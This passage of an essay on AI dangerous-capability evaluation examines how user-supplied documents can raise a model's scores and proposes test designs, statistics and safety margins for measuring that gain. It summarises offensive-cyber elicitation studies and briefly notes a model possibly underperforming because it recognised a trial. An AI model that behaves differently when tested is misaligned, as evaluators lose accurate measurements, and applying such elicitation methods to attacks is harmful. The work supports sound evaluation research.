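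Goemans and colleagues raise a similar problem with fine-tuning. A state might own a private database of software flaws that would provide better training examples than the evaluators have. Someone could also put the relevant entries in a prompt, which takes much less work than fine-tuning.

If documents add nothing on a proxy task that uses a well-known procedure, a developer could also wrongly conclude that they wouldn't help with a rarer and more dangerous procedure.

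### If the document does the work

One could object that if an expert's protocol doubles the model's score, the danger lies in the protocol, and withholding the model won't remove that danger when a person already has the protocol. This objection draws on marginal risk, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) defines as the increase in risk from an AI model relative to existing tools such as the internet.

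The objection is right that a context gain can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how much the model adds for someone who already has the document. Working that out requires four numbers, and the ones in this table are invented.

| Chance of success | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 20% |
| With AI | 25% | 50% |
| Added by AI | 15 points | 30 points |

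A trial without documents would find an uplift of 15 points, half the true figure of 30 for people who have the documents. The developer can't withdraw documents that people already have. It can only decide whether to give those people the model, which would raise their chance of success from 20% to 50%. In this case, applying the marginal-risk standard properly makes the model look more dangerous than it would in the trial.

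Having both the documents and the model raises success by 40 points. The documents alone would add 10 points and the model alone would add 15. The other 15 appear only when someone has both, so it doesn't help to ask whether the documents or the model is to blame.

A developer that expressed uplift as a ratio could miss the difference, because AI multiplies the chance of success by 2.5 in both columns. But harm depends on how many attempts succeed, and AI adds 15 successes per hundred attempts in the first column and 30 in the second.

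A trial without documents can also overstate how much AI helps people who have them. Suppose the success rate is 10% with neither, 45% with documents alone, 40% with AI alone and 50% with both. AI then adds 30 points for people without documents but only 5 for people with them, so the trial overstates the uplift for the second group sixfold. This happens when the model mostly supplies what the documents already contain. It may be why AI didn't help novices on the virology task, where they all had the key paper.

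The first pattern is more likely when people can't use the document by themselves, perhaps because it assumes training they lack or describes equipment they don't have. The model can then explain or adapt it. The second is more likely when the document gives clear instructions that its owner can follow.

Most trials measure only part of the table. For example, the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* varied only whether participants had access to AI, so it can't show what the model would add for someone with a private protocol.

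The share of people with documents matters too. If one person in twenty has them, the average uplift in the first example is 15.75 points, barely more than in the plain trial. A developer worried about large numbers of casual users could reasonably ignore the difference, but that would be a mistake if the people with documents belong to an organised group that is much more likely than the others to attempt an attack.

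### Small gains over a long chain

Most serious attacks take several steps, and a modest gain at each step can add up to a large one overall. If every step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n.$$

If a task has five independent steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each one, it completes the whole task about 8% of the time. At 75% per step, it completes the task about 24% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of 15 percentage points, while the chance of completing the whole task triples.

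The effect is even stronger near the top of the scale. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it falls to a half:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 98% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 34-step task without an error, and one that gets 99% right has about the same chance on a 69-step task. On a question set, that one-point gain would look like noise.

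A document rarely improves every step equally. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth only 10%, the whole chain succeeds less than 7% of the time. A document that raises the fifth step to 60% brings the total to about 39%. The same document would barely raise the total if another step were nearly impossible. An average gain across separate test questions is therefore a poor guide to the gain over a chain, unless the evaluator knows which step holds attackers back.

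Independence is a strong assumption, because people and models that do well at one step tend to do well at the next. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at 90% of steps and the other half at 30%. The average is still 60%, but about 30% of attackers complete all five steps, far more than the 8% that the formula gives. If documents raise the two groups to 95% and 55%, the average success rate per step again rises by 15 points, and the share of attackers who complete all five steps rises to about 41%. That is an increase by a factor of 1.4, rather than the tripling calculated under independence.

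Attackers can also retry a failed step. If the failure does no damage and the attacker notices it, allowing two independent attempts raises the chance of completing the step from 60% to 84%. The chance of completing all five steps is then about 42%, or about 72% if each attempt has a 75% chance of success instead of 60%.

Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, a model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The models had the knowledge and the plan they needed, and nearly all got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, was completing the task without error less than half the time. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own. Reasoning models weren't affected by earlier errors in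 this way, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps. For weaker models, though, a perfect procedure may not help much on a long task, because they struggle to carry it out.

Researchers still dispute whether agents fail at a steady rate on real tasks. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that they do, because a longer task has more steps that could end the attempt. He later changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual data can't show this, since a falling rate could appear just because some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

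Zhao also cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails a task once will therefore often keep failing it. One possible reason is that it lacks a fact it needs, in which case a document could help but more retries would not.

Risk models can avoid the independence assumption by using each step's probability of success once the attacker has completed the earlier ones. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) builds its cyberattack scenario this way. Multiplying these probabilities is correct even if the steps affect each other. But tests of separate skills don't measure these probabilities, so experts have to estimate them.

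Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also break attacks into steps. They combine the chance of success with the number of attackers, how often each one tries, and the damage per attack. Supplied material could affect any of these. For example, a clear procedure might persuade more people to try. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet, but their models show why a gain on a benchmark can't be read directly as an increase in risk.

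### How large a safety margin

If a developer can't supply every document an attacker might have, it can act at a score below the one it considers dangerous. Google DeepMind does this with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than its testers do. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind claims to have done enough elicitation to match those efforts but doesn't justify the claim.

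In 2023, Anthropic built its safety margin into the scoring by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. This allows for a model that succeeds only some of the time, but not for one that fails every time because it lacks a document.

Developers need some estimate of how much users could improve on a test result. AISI's figure for elicitation, equivalent to five to twenty times more training compute, matches the findings of Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques for improving a model after its main training and expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain:

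$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used to train the model, and $C'$ is the computing power needed to train a model that scores as well without the technique. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

The review covers some kinds of supplied material, but not experts' protocols, bug reports or skill packages. A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, given solved examples, beat a version with 13 billion parameters given none, a gain of about 2. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, the smaller version with examples beat the full model of 175 billion parameters without them, a gain of more than 26. Looking up similar passages in a database gave a gain of 43 on one text-prediction test and almost none on two others.

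Its estimates are also old. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the techniques it considers date from 2022 and 2023. Newer models already get part of this gain from their training. The same work reports Anthropic's informal estimate that such techniques add a further threefold gain each year. If users could apply all of those improvements to an already released model, a margin that was right on release day would be nine times too small after two years.

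Compute is a poor unit for measuring the gain from a document. Davidson and colleagues warn that the measure is meaningless when no amount of extra training would let the plain model do the task. This applies to private documents, because more training on public text can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain.

Direct measurements are more useful. METR (2024) tested agents based on GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR's work on prompts, tools and choosing between possible actions raised it further to 38%, but this second increase was not statistically significant. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the specialised harnesses did no better than METR's general ones with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

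These results suggest that a small margin may be enough to cover better prompts and harnesses, at least for a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent. They don't justify a small margin for documents. METR's eight-point gain came from changing how the agent worked, while the 17-point average gain in SkillsBench came from giving agents information they lacked or hadn't produced themselves. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks were different, but a developer that based its margin on METR's figure could easily underestimate how much documents improve a model's performance.

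No single margin will suit every test. A margin of ten points would be more than enough for familiar exam questions but too small for many tasks that depend on specialist procedures.

### Tests that already overstate the danger

Some researchers think the larger error is overstating the danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the stages of a biological attack and finds that AI gives a large uplift in forming ideas, where test scores are now close to the maximum. For the whole chain, including the practical work, the uplift is low and uncertain, and it hasn't risen steadily from one model to the next. On this view, adding documents to question sets would raise scores that already exaggerate the risk.

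A gain in planning may add little to the chance of a successful attack, because the physical steps can still fail. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 5% chance of then carrying it out in the laboratory, for an overall chance of 2.5%. If documents raise the chance of a sound plan to 65%, the overall chance rises to 3.25%, so a 15-point gain in planning adds only 0.75 percentage points to the chance of success. Documents about the laboratory work might help more, but the novices' experience with cell cultures and DNA suggests that written advice has limits there.

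The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an agent can carry out many of them from start to finish without any physical step.

A developer cannot assume that overstating the danger from novices makes up for understating the danger from trained teams with their own protocols, because those teams are more likely to succeed.

Low uplift in whole-chain trials may partly result from weak testing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than expected because it recognised it was in a trial.

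### Scores near a threshold

A missed gain can change a decision only if the plain score is just below the level at which the developer acts, which is the threshold minus a margin. If the threshold is 60% and the margin is 10 points, the developer acts at 50%. A model that scores 20% stays below the threshold even if documents add 17 points, and a model that scores 70% gets safeguards anyway. But the developer would wrongly release a model that scores 45% as safe, when users with good documents could get 62% from it.

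Most real thresholds are described in words, so a model is near one when the evidence leaves experts unsure whether it has been reached. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so a further gain would change little there. At the higher threshold, a gain from an organisation's unpublished protocols could matter.

If the developer relies on a comparison with an older model instead, a missed gain can matter at any score.

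### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct some mistakes after release. It can watch for misuse, repeat its tests when new documents or techniques appear, and tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues doubt that this will always work, because harm may come faster than the company can respond and withdrawing a product is expensive. But being able to make these corrections does make a small error in the original test less serious.

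None of this is possible once people have downloaded the weights. Barnett and Thiergart add that releasing the weights puts attackers in essentially the same position as evaluators, who can normally count on a version of the model and tools that attackers lack. The developer's margin then has to cover every document that users might supply for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights, including documents not yet written.

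## Test designs that would measure the gain

A developer can run the same tasks with and without supplied material, as in SkillsBench, to measure how far the score without that material falls below what well-equipped users would get. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluator also has to specify whose material the test imitates and make sure nobody picks documents to fit the test items.

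### Choosing the user and listing the material

The evaluator starts by describing one user or team in enough detail to determine what materials they could have. For example, "two trained biologists working outside their specialty, with a university library login, $5,000 and a month to prepare" is specific enough that two evaluators would draw up similar lists of documents, whereas "a skilled attacker" is too vague. A lone beginner with a search engine needs a separate list, because the gain could be very different.

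The evaluator then lists everything this user could obtain, with each item's source, price and how long it would take to get. For the two biologists, the list might include journal articles, equipment manuals, public protocols, solved textbook exercises and public skill packages. The evaluator leaves out another organisation's unpublished notes unless the user could plausibly buy or steal them.

A list like this can also expose a badly designed task. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticises a part of LAB-Bench in which the model must find errors that the test's authors inserted into public protocols. A real attacker could download the correct protocol, so Epoch AI questions what the score measures. An evaluator who had listed the user's documents would have noticed the problem before running the test.

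### Collecting and screening it

People who haven't seen the test items should collect the material. Someone who knows that one item concerns a contaminated cell culture will tend to include a page about contamination, perhaps without realising why. The collectors should know only the general kind of task and the user's budget and deadline. It's better to have two collectors work separately, because comparing the gains from their collections shows how much the result depends on who collected the material.

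A second person, who knows the test items, then screens both collections for leakage. A program can search for shared phrases, numbers and filenames, and a person can catch an answer given in different words. Another easy check is to give each collection to a model that is far too weak for the tasks. If the model now passes one, it may have copied the answer from a document, and the screener should read that document closely.

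Screening can also remove too much. A page that explains the method should stay, even if it helps a lot, because the evaluator is trying to measure that help. If a document that the user could really obtain contains the answer itself, deleting it makes the test unrealistic, so the evaluator should replace the task with one whose answer the user couldn't look up.

### Running both conditions

The two conditions should differ only in the supplied material, and the instructions in both should state the required answer format. Otherwise a document can raise the score just by showing the format, as happened in the tests of school maths and investment work.

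Internet access complicates the comparison because an agent without the supplied material may find the same document online. The difference in scores then measures the value of having the document ready, which is reasonable to measure for public documents but not for private ones. Evaluators should record which documents the agent opens in each condition. In one cybersecurity exercise, AISI allowed internet access to match what a capable attacker could do, and isolated the agents from its other systems.

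Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when an agent could use at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, from roughly 2 to 14 hours of skilled human work.

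The context gain could rise or fall with the token budget. If a manual saves an agent 5 million tokens of trial and error, it may help a lot on a small budget and not at all on a large one, where the agent would succeed without it. If the agent needs a long run to carry out a procedure, the gain may appear only on a large budget. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single score. An evaluator could plot one curve with the material and one without it, and the gap between them at each budget would be the context gain.

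*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a flat curve can mean either that extra computing power doesn't help or that the test's setup stopped the model from using it. Similarly, a context gain of zero can mean that the documents are useless or that the agent never opened them. A third condition, with irrelevant documents of the same length, would show whether the extra reading itself lowers the score and hides a benefit.

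### Working out whether the gain is real

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks in both conditions, with these invented results.

| | Passes with material | Fails with material |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without material | 35 | 5 |
| Fails without material | 20 | 40 |

With the material, 20 failures became successes and 5 successes became failures, so the context gain is 15 points. Some results would have changed even if the material had no effect, because models give different answers from one run to the next.

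McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 25 tasks that changed. If the material made no difference, each of these would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 25 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{25}{k}}{2^{25}} \approx 0.004$$

The sum counts the ways to get five or fewer heads, and doubling it adds the equally uneven splits in the other direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 250 tests, so the material probably had an effect.

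Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 100 tasks, the p-value would have been about 0.03. The p-value also depends on how many tasks change result. If the material had turned 35 failures into passes and 20 passes into failures, the gain would still have been 15 points, but the p-value would have been about 0.06.

A small p-value doesn't show how large the gain is. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24 points, so a developer with a 10-point safety margin still wouldn't know whether it was big enough.

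A large p-value doesn't show that the material is useless. For trials with people, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. The same method works here. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the model solves 13 only with the material and 13 only without it. The best estimate of the gain is then zero, and a gain above about 8 points is unlikely. If researchers had set 10 points as the smallest gain that would matter, this result would support the conclusion that the material made no important difference. With 30 tasks, of which the model solved 4 only with the material and 4 only without it, a gain of 15 points would still be plausible.

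All these calculations assume that tasks are independent. If 100 tasks draw on the same five documents, one excellent document could improve the results on 20 tasks at once, so the evidence is closer to five observations than to a hundred. Running each task three times doesn't create 300 independent tasks either. The evaluator should average the runs for each task and calculate the uncertainty across tasks, or across documents if many tasks share them.

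The average gain can also hide a large improvement on the one step that holds attackers back. Evaluators should therefore report both scores, the gain for each group of tasks, and how many tasks improved and how many got worse.

Evaluation reports also need to describe the material given to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were weak on detailed lists of elicitation conditions and on examples of test material. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a low score came from a model given a good manual or one given only the question.

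### Writing the plan down first

An evaluator who has seen the results could change the reported gain by choosing a different user, excluding another document as leakage or using the results from a different budget. Developers have a reason to prefer a small gain, because a large one could delay a release.

Preregistration limits this freedom. The evaluator files a time-stamped plan before collecting data, and readers can later compare it with what the evaluator did. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases, with evaluators registering the plan at the end of the third, just before data collection. They can still change the plan afterwards, but the final report must list and explain any changes.

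The plan for a test of supplied material should name the user, list the documents, and fix the screening rule, the budgets and the statistical analysis. It should also state how large a gain would change the developer's decision, because otherwise the developer could call almost any gain too small to matter.

A plan for a biology test might itself reveal hazardous information. Carro and colleagues allow plans to be registered privately, so that only a review board or a trusted third party can see them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes keep a secure registry and have independent experts review each study's methods before it begins.

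When a study tests several users, budgets and collections, one of the comparisons may look significant by chance. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a strict correction can hide a real risk, so they recommend reporting the results with and without it.

### Alternatives to a single paired comparison

Other designs measure different parts of what a user could gain, and an evaluator can combine several of them with the paired comparison.

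| Design | What it captures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic selection of demonstrations | The most useful examples in a collection for a particular model | Many runs on separate training items with known answers | Documents and procedures, and whether users could find such good examples |
| Graded levels of information | Which piece of information makes the difference | A full set of runs at each level | Information outside the chosen levels |
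| Counting expert help | How close a failing model is to success | An expert's time at every difficult step | A reliable chance of success |
| Open competition | Setups that the evaluator didn't think of | Prizes, staff and new tasks | Tasks too sensitive to publish, and material that entrants don't have |
| Fixed attacker budget | How much an attacker can improve an agent for a given sum | Computing power for the search | Outside material, unless the rules allow it |
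| Retesting after release | New documents, tools and techniques | Staff time and runs for every repeat | Harm that occurs before the next test |

Automatic selection suits tasks where examples help and right answers are easy to check. Graded levels come closest to the paired comparison, but cumulative levels like CyberGym's can't isolate the effect of each document. Testing every combination of three documents would isolate each effect, but it would take eight conditions instead of four.

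### Measuring how much help an agent needs

If a model fails every task with and without the material, the context gain is zero, even if the material brought the model much closer to success. Google DeepMind's 2024 dangerous-capability evaluations included a way to measure this progress. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk by one of the company's researchers, describes the result as the number of "bits of assistance" an agent needs to finish a task.

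When the agent gets stuck, the model generates several possible next actions, and a program ranks them by how probable the model considers each one. A human expert goes down the ranking and picks the first action that would make progress. If that is number $i$ in the ranking, the help costs

$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big)\ \text{bits}.$$

The model's first choice counts as 1 bit of help, its third as about 3.6 bits and its tenth as about 6.8. The evaluator adds up the bits over the whole task. The researcher hopes that this total will change gradually from one model to the next, so that a developer can predict when a model will reach a threshold. An evaluator could also use the total to measure a document's effect. If the agent needs 30 bits of help without a manual and 12 bits with it, the manual helped a lot, even though the agent could not complete the task unaided either time.

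The total is a poor guide to the actual chance of success, though. In Google DeepMind's method, $B$ bits of help correspond to a success rate of $2^{-B}$. Every step with expert help adds at least 1 bit, however easy it is, so twenty trivial steps add up to 20 bits. That implies a one-in-a-million chance of success for an agent that might have done all of them unaided. In a later check on ten short tasks, the estimates bore little relation to how often agents succeeded alone. Results also depend on the expert, so the same expert should help in both conditions, ideally without knowing which one included the manual.

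Evaluators can use fewer resources by dividing the task into milestones and counting how many the agent reaches. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also recommends this method. But a document may show the agent a different route to the goal. The agent would then succeed more often while reaching fewer of the milestones.

### Letting outsiders look for the best setup

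An evaluator's own staff may overlook a good approach, so Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, tried paying outsiders to find it. In March 2025, their group, Palisade Research, helped run a 48-hour capture-the-flag contest for AI agents and human teams, with 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool. Petrov and Volkov had used early tests with one of their own agents to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half of the challenges, but four of the seven competing agents each solved 19.

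One of those four had a harness that took about 500 hours to develop. Another took its designer 17 hours, and a third was Anthropic's ordinary Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest. The challenges were evidently too easy to show which setup was best. In a larger contest a week later, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and the adapted Claude Code solved 5. About two-thirds of those 62 challenges required interacting with outside machines, which Palisade hadn't designed the adapted Claude Code to do.

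Whether a competition finds the best approach depends on who enters. Palisade invited nine start-ups that work on AI for hacking. None accepted, though another start-up joined on its own initiative. The entrants also have to be good at using models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 participants in a contest and found that poor prompts and badly specified context often limited them more than the model's reasoning did. Autonomous agents, which chose their own prompts and tools, beat most human teams and came second overall.

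Neither contest measured the value of supplied material. An organiser could measure it by giving every entrant the same documents in one half of the contest and none in the other, with challenges of equal difficulty assigned at random to the two halves. The organiser could also require entrants to submit the notes and examples they used, so that evaluators could see what skilled users give a model.

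### Giving the attacker a budget

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, looked for the most an attacker could improve an agent within a set spending limit. Their starting agent, based on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, solved 58% of their 36 test challenges in a single attempt. They tried five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more turns per attempt, rewriting the prompt after a failure, fine-tuning the model on its own successes, and redesigning the agent's workflow.

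Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point, to above 81%. Part of the increase came from allowing more attempts, but rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than just trying again. Wei and colleagues used 54 separate challenges for the changes that needed practice tasks.

The largest gains require an attacker who can keep retrying from the same starting point. Someone analysing a file on their own computer can do this, but someone attacking a live system may lock themselves out after a few failures. An evaluator needs separate results for the two situations.

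Wei and colleagues excluded outside documents and expert help because these would make it unclear whether the danger came from the model or from the added material or help. The four-condition comparison, which tests people with the model, with the documents, with both and with neither, can separate the model's effect from that of the documents. A budget test could then include documents by giving each one a price. An attacker with $36 might do better to buy a technical manual than more computing power, and the test would show which purchase raised the score more.

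### Testing again after release

People may not find the best setup for a model until long after its first test. Petrov and Volkov cite InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges on which GPT-4o's reported success rate was at most 40%. Another team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a Google DeepMind researcher reports an improvement of about 30% from a few weeks of elicitation. Carro and colleagues say that evaluators miss problems that appear in realistic use partly because of too much emphasis on testing before release.

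When a developer retests a model, it should change one thing at a time. If it uses a new harness and new documents together, it won't know which one raised the score. The developer should also keep the original tasks private, because once people have discussed them online, an agent with web access can look up the answers. Retesting on a fixed schedule is easy to audit, but the developer should also retest when someone publishes a particularly useful procedure or skill package.

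### Making test material without creating a hazard

Good solved examples for weapons-related biology or chemistry would be dangerous in themselves. An expert who writes a clear, correct solution to a hazardous problem may put the information in a more usable form than existed before. An expert's collection of public documents carries some of the same risk, because choosing the right ones is difficult.

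Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by measuring the gain on a harmless task that needs similar skills. In one such task from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA procedure. The researchers also tried this on a real robot, with a human assistant giving OpenAI's o4-mini-high the manufacturer's instructions for the materials, photographs of the equipment and any error messages. All three experiments succeeded.

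It's possible to test supplied material in a real laboratory without using anything hazardous. But the team didn't run the experiment without the instructions, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions helped. The task may also be too easy now. In the simulated version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten runs, which leaves no room for a gain.

A better substitute would be a harmless but obscure procedure that models are unlikely to have learned. The evaluator could also alter the details of a familiar procedure, as some of the experts behind CL-bench did with real information. The altered procedure has to remain consistent and, if the task involves real laboratory work, succeed in practice.

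To check that the harmless task predicts performance on similar tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring its results to explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks that the researchers didn't use to build the prediction. This threshold is low, since up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. A gain of 15 points on the harmless task is therefore a rough guide to the gain on a dangerous one, and the developer should add to its margin to allow for the uncertainty.

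Some questions will still require hazardous documents. A government institute could use existing ones instead of writing new ones, keep them on an isolated system, limit access to a few vetted specialists and record every use. It could then publish the size of the gain without the documents or the model's answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* similarly sets out three reporting tiers that balance openness against the danger of spreading harmful information. The institute could usually publish the user profile, the number of tasks and the two scores, but it might have to withhold the list of documents.

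### Prompts and documents that nobody tried

A gain of 15 points from one collection doesn't rule out a gain of 30 points from a better one. Evaluators can't try every collection, but they can gather evidence about how much gain they are missing.

Evaluators can check whether further effort keeps raising the score. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and turns until the results stop improving, and showing this in the report. An evaluator could do the same with documents by adding those found by a third and a fourth independent collector. If the added documents don't raise the score, the chosen user would probably not gain much more from public material. A single private protocol could still help more than everything the collectors found, so this evidence is weaker for organisations with their own records.

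The developer has to cover what remains with a margin. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers currently express such margins in computing power or months of progress. A developer that has measured the context gain can express the margin in the same units as the test score. In the invented example, the gain could plausibly be as high as 24 points, so a cautious developer would allow for 24 points rather than 15, plus something for documents that nobody found.

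### The cost of extra conditions

Adding a condition with supplied material doubles the number of runs. AISI reports that runs on one set of cybersecurity challenges cost from under $1 to nearly $100 each, and up to $20 for most of the hard challenges. For 100 tasks with three runs each, the extra condition would cost about $6,000 at $20 per run and $30,000 at $100. Both totals are far below the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial, but testing four users at five budgets would multiply them by twenty.

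Evaluators can save money by stopping early on tasks where the result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate of a model's score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut 57–97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a single rare success may be what evaluators are looking for in a safety test.

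The savings may be smaller for long agent tasks, where evaluators already plan fewer repeats. When measuring a context gain, the evaluator should also stop only when the difference between the two conditions is precise enough, because it might be too uncertain to use even if each score is accurate to within 5 points.

Specialists' time may cost more than the computing. Collecting and screening documents could take weeks, but the documents don't depend on the model, so an institute could build one collection for each kind of user, keep it private and reuse it with occasional updates. It could also reserve the full comparison for models whose plain scores are close enough to a threshold for the gain to change the decision.

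### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often get too little access and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers but get little information about the model. The middle level adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and more background information. At the highest level, evaluators can examine the model fully and fine-tune it.

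A test of user-supplied material needs only the lowest level of access for its basic comparison, provided that the developer provides a version of the model that doesn't refuse the tasks, sets generous usage limits and keeps the model unchanged throughout. Evaluators who must wait for the public release may not get any of these. Charnock and colleagues note that a released product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough data for a statistically reliable result. Fine-tuning access would also help evaluators distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from a lack of skill.

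Time is a harder constraint. AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too short to start collecting documents, but an evaluator that already had a collection and a registered plan could run tasks from the first day.

Developers also worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or learn how to get around safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, access only to what each person needs, activity logs, and secure rooms for reading sensitive documents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose their three levels to fill that gap.

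Evaluators also have secrets to protect. When an institute puts a private protocol in a prompt, the protocol goes to the developer's servers, and a future model might learn it in training. A contract can require the developer to delete the prompts and keep them out of training data. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner, could in principle let the institute use its documents without revealing them to the developer or gaining access to the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale.
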